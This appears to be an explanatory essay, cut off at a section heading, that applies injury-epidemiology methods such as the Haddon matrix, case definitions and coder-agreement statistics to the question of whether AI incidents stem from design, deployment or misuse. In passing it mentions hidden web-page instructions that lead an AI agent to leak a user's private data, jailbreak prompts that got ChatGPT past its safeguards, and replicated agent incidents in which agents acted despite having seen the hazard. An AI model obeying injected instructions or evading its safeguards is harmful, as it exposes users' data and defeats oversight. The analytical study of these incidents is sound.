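# Do AI harms come from design, deployment or misuse? What injury surveillance methods can test

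## The question, and what injury research offers

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from the news, and together they hold thousands of entries. People cite them when arguing about where AI harm comes from. If most of it comes from misuse, the argument goes, governments should police users such as fraudsters, stalkers and people who make fake nudes. If most of it comes from how companies build the systems, governments should regulate the makers. If most of it comes from organizations such as hospitals or police forces giving an adequate system a job it cannot do, the duties should fall on those organizations.

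Each side of this debate can cite a count of AI incidents that supports it. TechRound, a technology news site, reported that Cybernews had categorised 346 incidents logged in 2025, classed 179 of them as deepfakes, and found misuse more often than technical faults. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and stressed causes inside organisations. Mia Hoffmann of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identified six mechanisms of harm from incident reports. A legislator who read only one of these analyses would come away with a definite idea of whom to regulate, but the results do not strictly contradict one another, because the researchers chose different incidents and categorised them differently.

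Part of the trouble is loose wording, so this section defines its terms. A *design cause* is a property of the AI system, set by its developer, without which the harm would not have happened or would have been smaller. A *deployment cause* is a feature of the system's setting, task or oversight that contributed to the harm. *Misuse* is use of a system against its developer's stated intentions. It is malicious if the user means harm and careless otherwise. *Foreseeable misuse* is misuse that the developer could have expected and designed against.

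Under these definitions, an incident can belong to more than one category. Suppose a nurse pastes patient notes into a consumer chatbot, and the notes later appear in a stranger's conversation. The nurse carelessly misused the product. Her hospital contributed a deployment cause by not giving her an approved tool, and the maker contributed a design cause by training its next model on the notes. The leak would not have happened without all three. "Most AI harm involves misuse" and "most AI harm has a design cause" can therefore both be true of the same hundred incidents, but a pie chart that assigns each incident to a single category will hide this.

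### The two databases

Most of the tallies rest on one of two collections. Editors build the first, the AI Incident Database (AIID), mainly from news reports, and they define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. They follow the example of aviation, where investigators have long archived crashes and near misses in shared databases. AI lacks aviation's settled definitions, so the editors accept or reject reports under rules that they expand as unusual cases arrive, as the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains. Atherton (2026) reports that the numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 numbers added since the beginning of May.

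The other collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. AIM is largely automated: a news service groups the world's articles into events, and language models sort the events that mention AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as any event where the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm counts as a hazard. In mid-September 2026 the OECD listed over 17,000 incidents and hazards together.

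The AIID files near harms as incidents, while the OECD files them as hazards, which alone would make their totals hard to compare. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two catalogues and a third, AIAAIC. They screened out reports in the OECD's AIM in which no harm had occurred, merged duplicates, and ended with 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the AIM. The number of AI incidents, whether 1,600 or 9,000, depends a good deal on the *case definition*, the epidemiologist's term for a written rule about which events count.

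Neither definition requires anyone to establish a cause. The OECD's definition mentions development, use and malfunction, which resemble categories of cause, but any one of them is enough for an event to be included.

### From careless people to moving energy

Injury researchers had a similar dispute over drivers, cars and roads. The historian John Burnham, in Rorotoko's *Accident Prone* (2009), describes how people first saw accidents as acts of God and then as the result of carelessness. Around the First World War, psychologists proposed that certain people were accident prone. This was kinder than blame, but it still located the problem in the person. Engineers later located it in the equipment and the surroundings.

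In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon compared deaths in a typhoid outbreak among a circus troupe with deaths in a nightclub fire, and showed that the two followed a similar pattern. He proposed analysing accidents as epidemiologists analysed disease, through a triad of *host* (the person harmed), *agent* (the thing that does the damage) and the *environment* in which they meet (Hulme and Finch, 2015, *From monocausality to systems thinking*).

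Gordon then made a mistake that matters for AI when he chose objects, such as a loose board or a glass-paneled door, as his agents. William Haddon, a physician and the first head of the US federal road safety agency, explained the error in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980). In epidemiology, an agent is something without which the particular damage cannot occur, as malaria cannot occur without the malaria parasite. A loose board does not meet this definition because people often fall without one.

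The psychologist James Gibson found a better candidate in 1961. He wrote that injuries come only from an exchange of energy, which can be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached the same view three months later, apparently without having read Gibson, and added cases where something blocks the body's normal use of energy, such as drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning. He classed the board and the door as *vehicles*, objects that carry the agent to the host. A car carries kinetic energy to a human body much as a mosquito carries the parasite.

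In practice, this change of terms shifted the question from who caused the crash to what caused the injuries. Hugh De Haven had already studied people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and showed how much force a body can take if the impact is well managed. By Haddon's account, most vehicle occupants who died in crashes would have lived if the makers had packaged them better. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) gives the example of a driver who misses a car coming from his right at an intersection. People blame the driver, but seldom the building that blocked his view or the car's narrow field of vision.

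Baker and Haddon also rejected the idea that the main cause of a harm should determine its remedy, an idea on which the AI dispute depends. They acknowledged that between half and three-quarters of the drivers who apparently caused the crashes that killed them had been drinking, but held that the relative importance of the contributing factors should not decide which countermeasures to choose. An airbag protects people whether the crash starts with a drunk, inexperienced or suicidal driver or with a blown tyre. By contrast, a careful trial of television messages urging people to wear seat belts had found no increase in belt use.

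If they are right, showing that most AI harm is misuse would not show that the answer is to police users, because changing the product may be the easiest way to stop a misuser. Haddon had a stake in this argument, though, since he was by then president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and in a long fight with carmakers over airbags. The argument is also only about reducing damage, and a court deciding who pays still needs to know who did what. And a maker can do little about a model that a criminal runs on his own computer with the safeguards removed.

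### The matrix

Around 1970 Haddon crossed the triad with time. The result is the Haddon matrix, still a standard tool of injury prevention. Empty, it looks like this:

| Phase | Host | Agent and vehicle | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | | | | |
| Event | | | | |
| Post-event | | | | |

The rows follow the course of an injury. The pre-event row holds factors that make the damaging encounter more or less likely, the event row holds factors that determine how much damage it does, and the post-event row holds factors that determine how well the victim recovers. The columns follow the triad, with the environment split into the physical setting and the laws and customs that apply there. Haddon used an industrial machine as an example. Before anything goes wrong, an employer can train the worker (host), shield the moving parts (vehicle) or improve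 supervision (environment). An automatic shutoff that acts once the machine has caught a sleeve belongs in the event row. The emergency release and the medical care that follows belong in the post-event row.

Researchers have also fitted injury records to the matrix to evaluate how useful the records are. *Utilizing Haddon matrix to assess nonfatal commercial fishing injury factors* did this with existing records for fishermen in Oregon and Washington. Cells that researchers can't fill point to information missing from the records. Researchers could test AI incident databases in the same way.

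Haddon cautioned, however, that his analysis "does not center on causation per se" but on the means of reducing damage. Pasteurising milk, for example, worked before anyone knew which germs were in it. A completed matrix lists the points where someone could have intervened, but not the share of harm each point accounts for, and counting the entries in its cells does not measure that share.

### Fitting AI systems into the triad

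Some of the translation is easy. The host is the person harmed. Deployment belongs mostly to the environment: the task, the workplace and the supervision. Design belongs with the agent or the vehicle. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar division, without drawing on Haddon, by splitting causes into system factors and contextual factors. (Its "AI agents" are programs that carry out tasks on their own, unrelated to the epidemiologist's agent.) In its example, hidden instructions on a web page cause such a program to send a user's private data to a stranger. The program's failure to filter its input is a system factor, and the malicious page is a contextual one. The boundary is not always so clear. The same framework mentions the reward function, the part of a system that scores its behaviour, which is inside the system but encodes a goal taken from the task.

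By Haddon's standard, an AI system is usually the vehicle of harm and not the agent, for the same reason that Gordon's loose board was not the agent. Swindlers emptied bank accounts long before they could clone a voice. Sadowski (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *You vs. the robot factory*, a conference abstract on occupational safety. He argues that because software has no physical substance, an algorithm can mediate physical, chemical and biological hazards but cannot directly create them. When a robot arm breaks a rib, mechanical energy causes the injury, and the algorithm only controls when and how the arm moves.

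Sadowski makes an exception for psychosocial hazards, which he thinks algorithms can create directly. The exception is large, because much of what the databases collect is humiliation, lost money, wrongful suspicion or despair. These harms involve no transfer of energy between bodies and have no injury threshold to measure. It is safest to treat the AI system as a vehicle and accept that for many harms there is no physical energy to enter in the agent column. Sadowski's abstract is short and concerns only workplaces, but his division of the remedies carries over well to the distinction between deployment and design. Some controls lie in the design of the work, which the organisation using the system decides, and others in the design of the software, which may be up to a separate vendor.

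Of the three, misuse fits Haddon's matrix least well. On the road, the reckless driver is often also the casualty, so his behaviour goes in the host column, though this works less well when he hits a pedestrian. With AI, the misuser and the victim are often different people. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that those harmed are frequently not the system's users. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice after ignoring its warnings is both a careless misuser and a host, but a man who forges his colleague's voice is not a host. Haddon mentions assassins among the "vectors and vehicles of injury", a vector being a living carrier, which would put the forger beside the tool he uses. He could also go in the social environment, along with the laws that fail to deter him. If the maker could have foreseen the forgery, part of the matter also belongs under the design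 of the vehicle. Misuse has no cell of its own, which suggests that misuse and design are not alternatives of the same kind.

No published study appears to have applied a Haddon matrix to AI incidents. Any matrix for an AI system, such as the one for Tesla's Autopilot below, therefore illustrates how the method would work and is not based on validated coding.

### Three ways a count can mislead

Even when the concepts are clearly defined, a claim like "most incidents are misuse" can be unreliable because of how causes were coded, how events were recorded, or because exposure wasn't measured.

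Coders depend on what they can infer from a file. An aviation investigator has flight logs and wreckage, while someone who codes an AIID entry usually has newspaper articles. Developers' own accounts are rare. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AIID invited official responses to incidents and received very few. Labels also depend on the definitions used. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AIID's editors listed them as deployers alongside Meta, so a tally based on the AIID's labels could count such an attack as a deployment problem. Allmendinger and colleagues set these labels aside and used the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, under which a person who uses a system privately is not a deployer.

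Researchers can apply a stricter test of causation when they can rerun an event. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt security incidents involving AI agents in test environments, and counted an element of the environment as a cause only if changing that element alone lowered the harm. Whether an incident repeated depended mostly on the environment and the task, and much less on which model was running. This does not rule out design causes, because comparing models cannot reveal a design flaw they all share, such as a failure to notice hazards. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard, but in none of the 164 did it name the hazard in its own text before acting.

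Recording concerns which events reach the list. This depends heavily on which events the news covers and, to a lesser extent, on editors' habits. Atherton notes that the AIID's additions from May to July 2026 included a cluster of reports from Kosovo and a number of autonomous-vehicle incidents, partly because the editors had been working through older material. Anyone who read those additions as a trend would wrongly conclude that incidents in Kosovo had surged.

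Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm: miles driven, conversations held, decisions made. The AIID's editors point to aviation's record, in which deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and that figure is per passenger mile. For most kinds of AI harm nobody outside the companies has anything like passenger miles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that a raw count runs together how widely people use a system, how often use leads to harm, and how readily anyone reports it. These multiply:

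recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

A hypothetical example shows how far this can distort a percentage. Suppose misuse and design flaws each cause 1,000 separate harms in a year, and journalists report one in ten of the misuse cases and one in fifty of the design cases. The database then holds 100 misuse entries and 20 design entries, so misuse accounts for 83 per cent of the entries but only half of the harms. If the coders also mistake a quarter of the design entries for misuse, the figure rises to 88 per cent. Even the true share would not measure the risk per use. If the design harms arose in ten million ordinary uses and the misuse harms in ten thousand abusive ones, an abusive use was a thousand times as likely as an ordinary one to hurt someone.

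Mengesha and colleagues take their remedies from infectious disease epidemiology. They argue that AI systems resemble pathogens in that both meet populations of unknown size, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy. So they ask analysts to fix a precise case definition, estimate harm and exposure separately, and abstain where the evidence is too thin. Most existing AI work that borrows from public health uses this sort of epidemic surveillance, which is well suited to problems of recording and exposure. It can show whether harm per conversation is rising, but studies of drivers, cars and roads are more useful for working out whether the maker, the adopter or the user could have stopped it.

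## The AI Incident Database, coded for cause in two ways

Two groups have labelled incidents in the AIID by cause, and their main findings differ. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, coded a random sample of 200 incidents by hand and found that the most common problem, present in 89 of them, was an AI system getting something wrong. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues AI risks, uses a language model to label the whole database for its AI Incident Tracker. By its count, about half of all incidents are intentional, malicious actors are the largest risk domain, and only 2 per cent of incidents arise before deployment.

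Both started from the same collection of news reports, so most of the disagreement must come from the coding.

### Six mechanisms

Hoffmann derived her categories from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated in detail. Those incidents were not a random selection, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, so she then tried the categories on a fresh random sample. In each incident she looked for the "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from the deployment of an AI system to the damage. A mechanism is whatever shaped that chain. Only the first three of her six mechanisms involve someone intending harm.

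| Mechanism | What happens | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system in order to do harm | Apps that make fake nudes of real people |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | Forum users who faked celebrities' voices to say hateful things |
| Attacks on AI systems | Someone hacks or tricks a system into harmful behaviour | Prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards |
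| AI failures | A system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | A risk score that wrongly rated black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones |
| Failures of human oversight | The people who should correct a system fail to | Staff who upheld a voice-recognition tool's accusations of cheating in a language test |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone put it | Gunshot sensors in Chicago that kept police busy and slowed their response to emergency calls |

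These categories don't match design, deployment and misuse, despite their similar names. "Harm by design" covers only harm that developers intended, so it is much narrower than design as a cause. "AI misuse" covers only malicious misuse, which leaves out a student who has a chatbot do his homework. Oversight failures and integration harms are mostly deployment causes.

The largest category, the 89 AI failures, is the hardest to assign to design or deployment. Errors can be a sign of a badly built system, but Hoffmann thinks the number suggests that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably perform. The database contains at least eleven wrongful arrests that followed a faulty facial recognition match, and she counts these as AI failures. In each case, the developer's software produced the false match and police officers made the arrest. So the count cannot settle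 the argument between those who would regulate makers and those who would regulate adopters.

The language test shows why Hoffmann allowed an incident to have several mechanisms. The testing company's software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before the company threw out a result, and they threw out more than half of the flagged ones, after which the British government cancelled thousands of visas. The checking was poor, but the software had also failed, because it flagged nearly every recording. Since an incident can count under more than one mechanism, Hoffmann's totals add up to more than 200. The 89 are 44.5 per cent of the incidents, with a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, and some of them had other causes as well.

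### The 48 cases that could be either

In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether a developer had built the system for harm or a user had misused an ordinary one. Suppose a newspaper reports that a boy used "an AI app" to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph. The incident is harm by design if the app was built for that purpose, and misuse if it is a general image generator. An outsider usually cannot see which model the app was running, and the reporter may not know either.

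These cases are 24 per cent of the sample, so they can move the result a long way:

| How many of the 48 are misuse | Added to the misuse share | Added to the harm-by-design share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 24 points |
| Half | 12 points | 12 points |
| All | 24 points | 0 points |

These points are added to the percentage of confirmed cases. If, hypothetically, there were 20 confirmed cases of each kind, misuse and harm by design could each account for anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent of the sample. Either could be more than three times as common as the other.

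A bigger sample would not help much. Coding every incident in the database would remove the seven-point margin on the AI failures, but if the rest of the database resembles the sample, about a quarter of incidents would still be undetermined because the system involved is unknown. The system's identity matters for policy because a ban on nudity apps would not address a general-purpose generator with weak safeguards.

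The uncertainty about how to classify the 48 cases does not affect the split between intentional and unintentional harm, because somebody meant harm in all of them. Hoffmann reports that most incidents in her sample came from unintentional mechanisms.

### How the tracker labels an incident

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains how he built the tool behind the tracker. It sends the news reports on each incident to a language model, which summarises them, identifies the harms and assigns the labels. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm from the structured summary alone, because he found that commentary in the original articles led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short justification for each label, so that a person can find out why a label is wrong.

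The labels for cause come from the MIT causal taxonomy, which has three fields. *Entity* is the main cause as the source presents it: a human, an AI or something else. *Intent* is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Another taxonomy sorts incidents into seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious actors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the causal taxonomy was designed to classify risks, such as those a research paper warns about, and was applied to actual incidents later.

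The AI Incident Database shows the tool's labels for 988 incidents, presumably an older batch, because incident numbers have since passed 1,600.

| Field | Most common label | Next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 (71%) | Human: 281 (28%) | 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 (57%) | Intentional: 416 (42%) | 12 (1%) |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 (97%) | Before: 22 (2%) | 8 (1%) |

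The tool labelled an AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, but labelled only 572 incidents as something other than intentional. At least 127 incidents must therefore be both intentional and caused by an AI. The intent in these incidents is probably not the AI's own. The taxonomy classes "generating harmful content" as an action of the AI, so a fraud with a cloned voice can have an AI as its entity and a human fraudster's purpose as its intent. The intent field records whether a harm served a goal, but not whose goal it was. The 42 per cent of incidents labelled intentional is therefore not a count of human misusers, nor is the 71 per cent attributed to an AI a count of design flaws.

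### Where the two pictures part

Unintentional incidents are still a majority in the older batch, as they are for Hoffmann, so part of the gap between her result and the tracker's current "about half" comes from the dates of the incidents covered. Hoffmann published in October 2025, when the database held a little over 1,200 incidents, and the tracker also includes later ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. These changes may partly reflect shifts in news coverage rather than in the incidents that occur.

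The difference in categories explains more of the gap. In the batch of 988, malicious actors are the largest domain with 283 incidents, just ahead of "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" with 261. But many incidents that the tracker files under discrimination or misinformation would count as AI failures under Hoffmann's definition. Three subdomains come close to that definition: lack of capability or robustness (253), unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (115), and false or misleading information (105). They total 473 incidents, or 48 per cent, close to her 44.5 per cent. The match is rough, because a discriminatory outcome need not involve any error by the system. Malicious actors rank first in the tracker largely because its taxonomy splits failures, but not malicious use, across several domains.

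Fake nudes show the categories pulling in opposite directions. Hoffmann classes an app built to make them as harm by design, which puts the responsibility on the developer. The tracker's taxonomy lists "humiliating or sexual imagery" under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, part of the domain of malicious actors and misuse. One coding of the same incident favours banning the product, and the other favours prosecuting the user. (Coding intent separately from mechanism, as the tracker's causal fields try to do, is a better approach to harms of this sort.)

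The tracker also allows only one label in each field, so its charts leave out contributing causes that Hoffmann could record by ticking several mechanisms. Traffic researchers had the same problem with overlapping causes decades ago.

The rules for intent differ too. When evidence is limited, Hoffmann presumes that nobody intended the harm. For example, Starbucks used software to schedule shifts around predicted customer traffic, which left workers with erratic hours and incomes. She calls this integration harm because the company probably did not set out to cause hardship. The MIT definition of intent depends on whether the outcome was expected, and a firm that schedules purely to save on wages might well expect some hardship, so a coder could defensibly mark the case as intentional. Hoffmann's rule is reasonable because the alternative is to accuse companies on a guess, but it moves doubtful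 cases from harm by design to deployment.

Narrowing the sample can change the answer. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, keeping only those in which a generative system was at fault. Like Hoffmann, they recorded every failure that applied. They found that most incidents came from problems of use, and that the people harmed were mostly not the users. The focus on generative systems probably explains much of the difference from Hoffmann's results. A face-swapping tool is more useful to a malicious user than a sentencing algorithm is, and a sample without sentencing algorithms will contain fewer of the failures in Hoffmann's largest category.

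### Why nearly everything happens after deployment

The 2 per cent figure for incidents before deployment does not show that design causes are rare, because the timing field does not separate design from deployment as causes. The taxonomy defines timing as the stage at which the risk "is presented as occurring", and takes deployment to mean that end users, and not only developers, are using the product. An AI incident is a harm or near harm, and a system rarely harms anyone before someone uses it. Similarly, a car that leaves the factory with broken brakes will usually crash after it is sold. Incidents caused by design flaws can therefore be coded as occurring after deployment.

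Arkansas's home care programme for people with disabilities illustrates the difference. The state introduced an algorithm that used a health questionnaire to set each person's care hours, and many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. Scrutiny during a court case revealed errors in how the software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Its calculations were wrong for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. The errors were in the software from the start, but the harm began when the state put it into use. Under the definition above, the timing is therefore post-deployment, although on any ordinary view the cause was the software's design.

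The repository's wording is inconsistent on this point. Its June 2026 update describes the causal taxonomy as covering the stage of the AI lifecycle that "the harm stems from", which is different from when the harm occurred and more useful to know. In Arkansas, the harm stemmed from how the system was built but occurred after its release. The language model labelled 97 per cent of incidents post-deployment, so its labels seem to record when harm occurred.

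### Do two coders agree?

Before anyone relies on labels like these, it is worth knowing whether two people who read the same reports would choose the same ones. A simple percentage of matches is too generous, because coders sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 50 of the same 100 incidents intentional and the other 50 unintentional. We would expect them to agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieve. If they agree on 80 incidents, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

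Kappa matters most when one label is far more common than the others, as in the timing field. If two coders each placed 6 of 200 incidents before deployment, and only one incident was on both lists, they would still agree on 190 of the 200, or 95 per cent. But coders who each assigned six such labels at random would agree 94.2 per cent of the time, so kappa is only 0.14. Despite their high raw agreement, the two coders have almost no shared idea of what a pre-deployment incident is.

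The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot that tested the tracker's labels in this way. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, and the researchers compared the labels from eight language models with these. For labels with a natural order, such as severity, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

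On the usual scale, agreement between the two reviewers was "fair" for the severity of harm (weighted kappa 0.31) and "moderate" for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act (0.56). The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model matched or beat the human figures on every taxonomy, but they tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to write the clarifications. They plan to test the revised instructions on other incidents.

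Every model comfortably beat the human baseline on the causal labels, but two features of the test make that result less encouraging for the tracker. The researchers measured exact matches on these labels without correcting for chance, and one of the three labels is timing. A model that answered "post-deployment" every time, without reading anything, would probably do very well on that third of the test.

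The baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds, because it measures how often the two reviewers matched each other, while the researchers scored the models against the consensus. Suppose the reviewers differed on 6 of the 30 causal ratings, and the consensus matched each reviewer on three of those. The human baseline would be 24 out of 30, but each reviewer would have matched the consensus on 27. A model that matched the consensus on 25 would beat the baseline and still do worse than either reviewer.

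Ten incidents can show that a model has badly misunderstood a taxonomy, as happened with the EU risk levels, but they are too few to give a useful error rate. If two coders agree on eight incidents out of ten, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 44 and 97 per cent. The 30 causal ratings add less information than 30 independent ratings would, because each incident supplies three of them and a confusing article can distort all three. The repository documents this limitation and treats a difference of one or two incidents as noise.

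Even perfect agreement between coders is weak evidence of reliability when the sample is this small. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts failures of AI systems into classes, an outside engineer and the author agreed on all 20 incidents that both had labelled, for a kappa of 1.00. Coders whose true rate of agreement was only 86 per cent would still agree on all 20 about one time in twenty. The engineer had also marked four incidents as ambiguous. In two of them a model had invented legal advice or citations, so the mechanism belonged in one class and the legal consequences in another. The two coders chose the same label, but another label would have been defensible.

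### Agreement about a story with a piece missing

Nobody publishes a figure for how often coders agree on the cause labels that would matter most to a regulator, such as whether an incident was harm by design or misuse. Two people independently classified every incident in CSET's earlier annotation, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, but Hoffmann gives no agreement figure for her 200 incidents. Such a figure would still measure only how consistently coders apply the labels.

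Before the Arkansas lawsuit, a newspaper could have reported that the state had brought in an algorithm and that disabled people had lost care. Two careful coders might both have concluded that the software was working as intended and that the state had used it to cut costs. They would have coded the case as integration harm, a deployment cause, and agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1. But they would both have been wrong, or at least have missed the main point, because the software had errors that came out only when the lawsuit forced the agency and its supplier to inspect it. The pilot's reviewers were told to use only the reports. That makes the comparison between people and language models fair, but the reviewers' consensus is then the best reading of the articles and not necessarily what happened.

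*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls uncertainty about causes and technical details unavoidable and recommends recording it. In one of the taxonomies it describes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, coders mark which technical causes are known and which are only likely. Coders had applied it to 188 incidents when the paper was written. Mylius's tool also rates whether the reports contain enough information for a reliable label. A chart that included such ratings would be less tidy, but it would show how much of the total is based on guesses.

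Using a language model to code causes carries a particular risk, because it can fill gaps in a report with plausible guesses. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify which work tasks were exposed to AI in 286 incidents. The model's agreement with two researchers' consensus was respectable, with a kappa of 0.76. It mostly erred by naming tasks that sounded right but did not belong to the sector in question. Such errors are probably more likely when coding causes, because articles usually mention the task but often leave out the cause.

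### One cause per child

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded far more incidents than Hoffmann did, and reached a conclusion that sounds almost opposite to hers. They collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed a child, and found that model defects were a minor part of the problem. Only 47 of the incidents came from the AIID, and 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. The codebook arranges failures by stage, from design through development and release to use, but the published totals are for four families that cut across those stages:

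| Family of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual deployment | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The shares add up to 100 percent because the coders counted only one primary failure per incident, the "most proximal" one, meaning the one most directly implicated in the harm. For example, when schoolboys in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nudes of their classmates, the coders recorded malicious use as the primary failure. They also noted a contributing failure, that anyone could use the tool on pictures of identifiable children, but did not count it in the totals.

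A rule like this tends to favour whatever came last before the harm, and developers' decisions usually come early. But it doesn't always work that way. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure of the model, although they remark that the model's error was ordinary and that the severity came from the procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. By that account, the school's procedure was the most proximal failure. Recording every contributing failure, as Li and colleagues did, would have let the coders include both.

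The shares depend as much on where the boundaries between families are drawn as on the rule. The deployment family includes 146 incidents of "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", such as a chatbot whose manner encourages a child to treat it as a friend. A developer chooses that manner, so it is a design cause under the usual definition. Moving those incidents to the model failures would cut deployment's share from 59 to 48 per cent and raise the developers' share from 15 to 26 per cent.

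Jiao and colleagues tested their coding properly, by having two people independently label 150 randomly chosen incidents. Their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. By the usual convention that is just enough for tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The labellers disagreed most over neighbouring categories, such as breaking the norms of a setting and breaking its rules. Both belong to the deployment family, so confusing them would not change the family totals.

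Sexual imagery is more of a worry, because the coders split it between deployment and misuse. Of the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, they put 138 under violated norms and 78 under broken rules, both of which count as deployment, and 100 under malicious use. In some of those 216 deployment incidents, a company may well have ignored its duties. But someone usually has to ask for a sexual image of a child, and the coders did not count that request as misuse in those incidents.

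## Traffic crash studies: driver, vehicle or road

Most claims about how many road crashes come from drivers, vehicles or roads go back to two large US studies in which investigators went to the scene instead of relying on news reports. The studies seem to agree about drivers, with 93 per cent in one and 94 per cent in the other. But the share for the road and its surroundings was 34 per cent in the first study and 2 per cent in the second, and for vehicles it was 13 per cent and 2 per cent. Cars and roads changed in the thirty years between the studies, but most of the gap is probably because the studies had different rules for counting causes.

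### Indiana: causes that overlap

In the early 1970s the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid Indiana University to find out what caused crashes in one county. *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977) describes three levels of investigation. The first used police reports and licence records for the whole county. For the second, technicians went to the scenes of 2,258 crashes soon after they happened, interviewed drivers and measured skid marks. For the third, a team that included a psychologist, an automotive engineer and a crash reconstruction specialist examined 420 of these crashes in depth and inspected the cars in its own garage.

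The researchers defined a cause as a deficiency without which the accident would not have occurred. In one of their examples, a driver in heavy traffic brakes too late behind a stopped car, and his front brakes have failed. The brake failure is a cause if working brakes would have stopped him in time. If he would still have hit the car, but more slowly, the failure only made the crash more severe. His inattention could also be a cause, and the team could record as many causes as it found.

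The team also rated its confidence in each one, with "certain" meaning roughly 95 per cent and "probable" roughly 80 per cent. The well-known figures are in the right-hand column, which also includes factors that only made a crash worse.

| Kind of factor | Certain cause | Certain or probable |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% |
| Environment | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% |

The right-hand column adds up to 139 per cent because many crashes had more than one kind of cause:

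| Kinds of cause in the crash | Share of the 420 |
|---|---|
| Human only | 57.1% |
| Human and environment | 26.4% |
| Human and vehicle | 6.2% |
| Environment only | 3.3% |
| All three | 2.9% |
| Vehicle only | 2.4% |
| Vehicle and environment | 1.2% |
| None at this level of confidence | 0.5% |

If the team had been required to name one cause per crash, the same findings would have allowed it to attribute anywhere from 57 to 93 per cent of crashes to drivers, 3 to 34 per cent to the environment and 2 to 13 per cent to vehicles.

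The researchers compared each driver with an alert, sober person who drove defensively, but they compared each car only with its condition as manufactured. This made the test stricter for drivers than for carmakers, because a car was not counted as deficient for lacking a safety feature that its maker had never fitted. Treat and colleagues acknowledge that they would have recorded many more vehicle causes if they had treated radar-operated anti-lock brakes as normal equipment. They also left out anything that mattered only once the crash had begun, such as seat belts. The 12.6 per cent therefore mostly reflects worn tyres and failed brakes, and is a poor guide to how well companies designed their cars.

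Treat and colleagues also acknowledged that people who know an accident happened tend to think it was more avoidable than it was. The team had no outside check on its judgments, and it warned that removing a factor would not necessarily prevent the percentage of crashes it had attributed to that factor.

### One critical reason per crash

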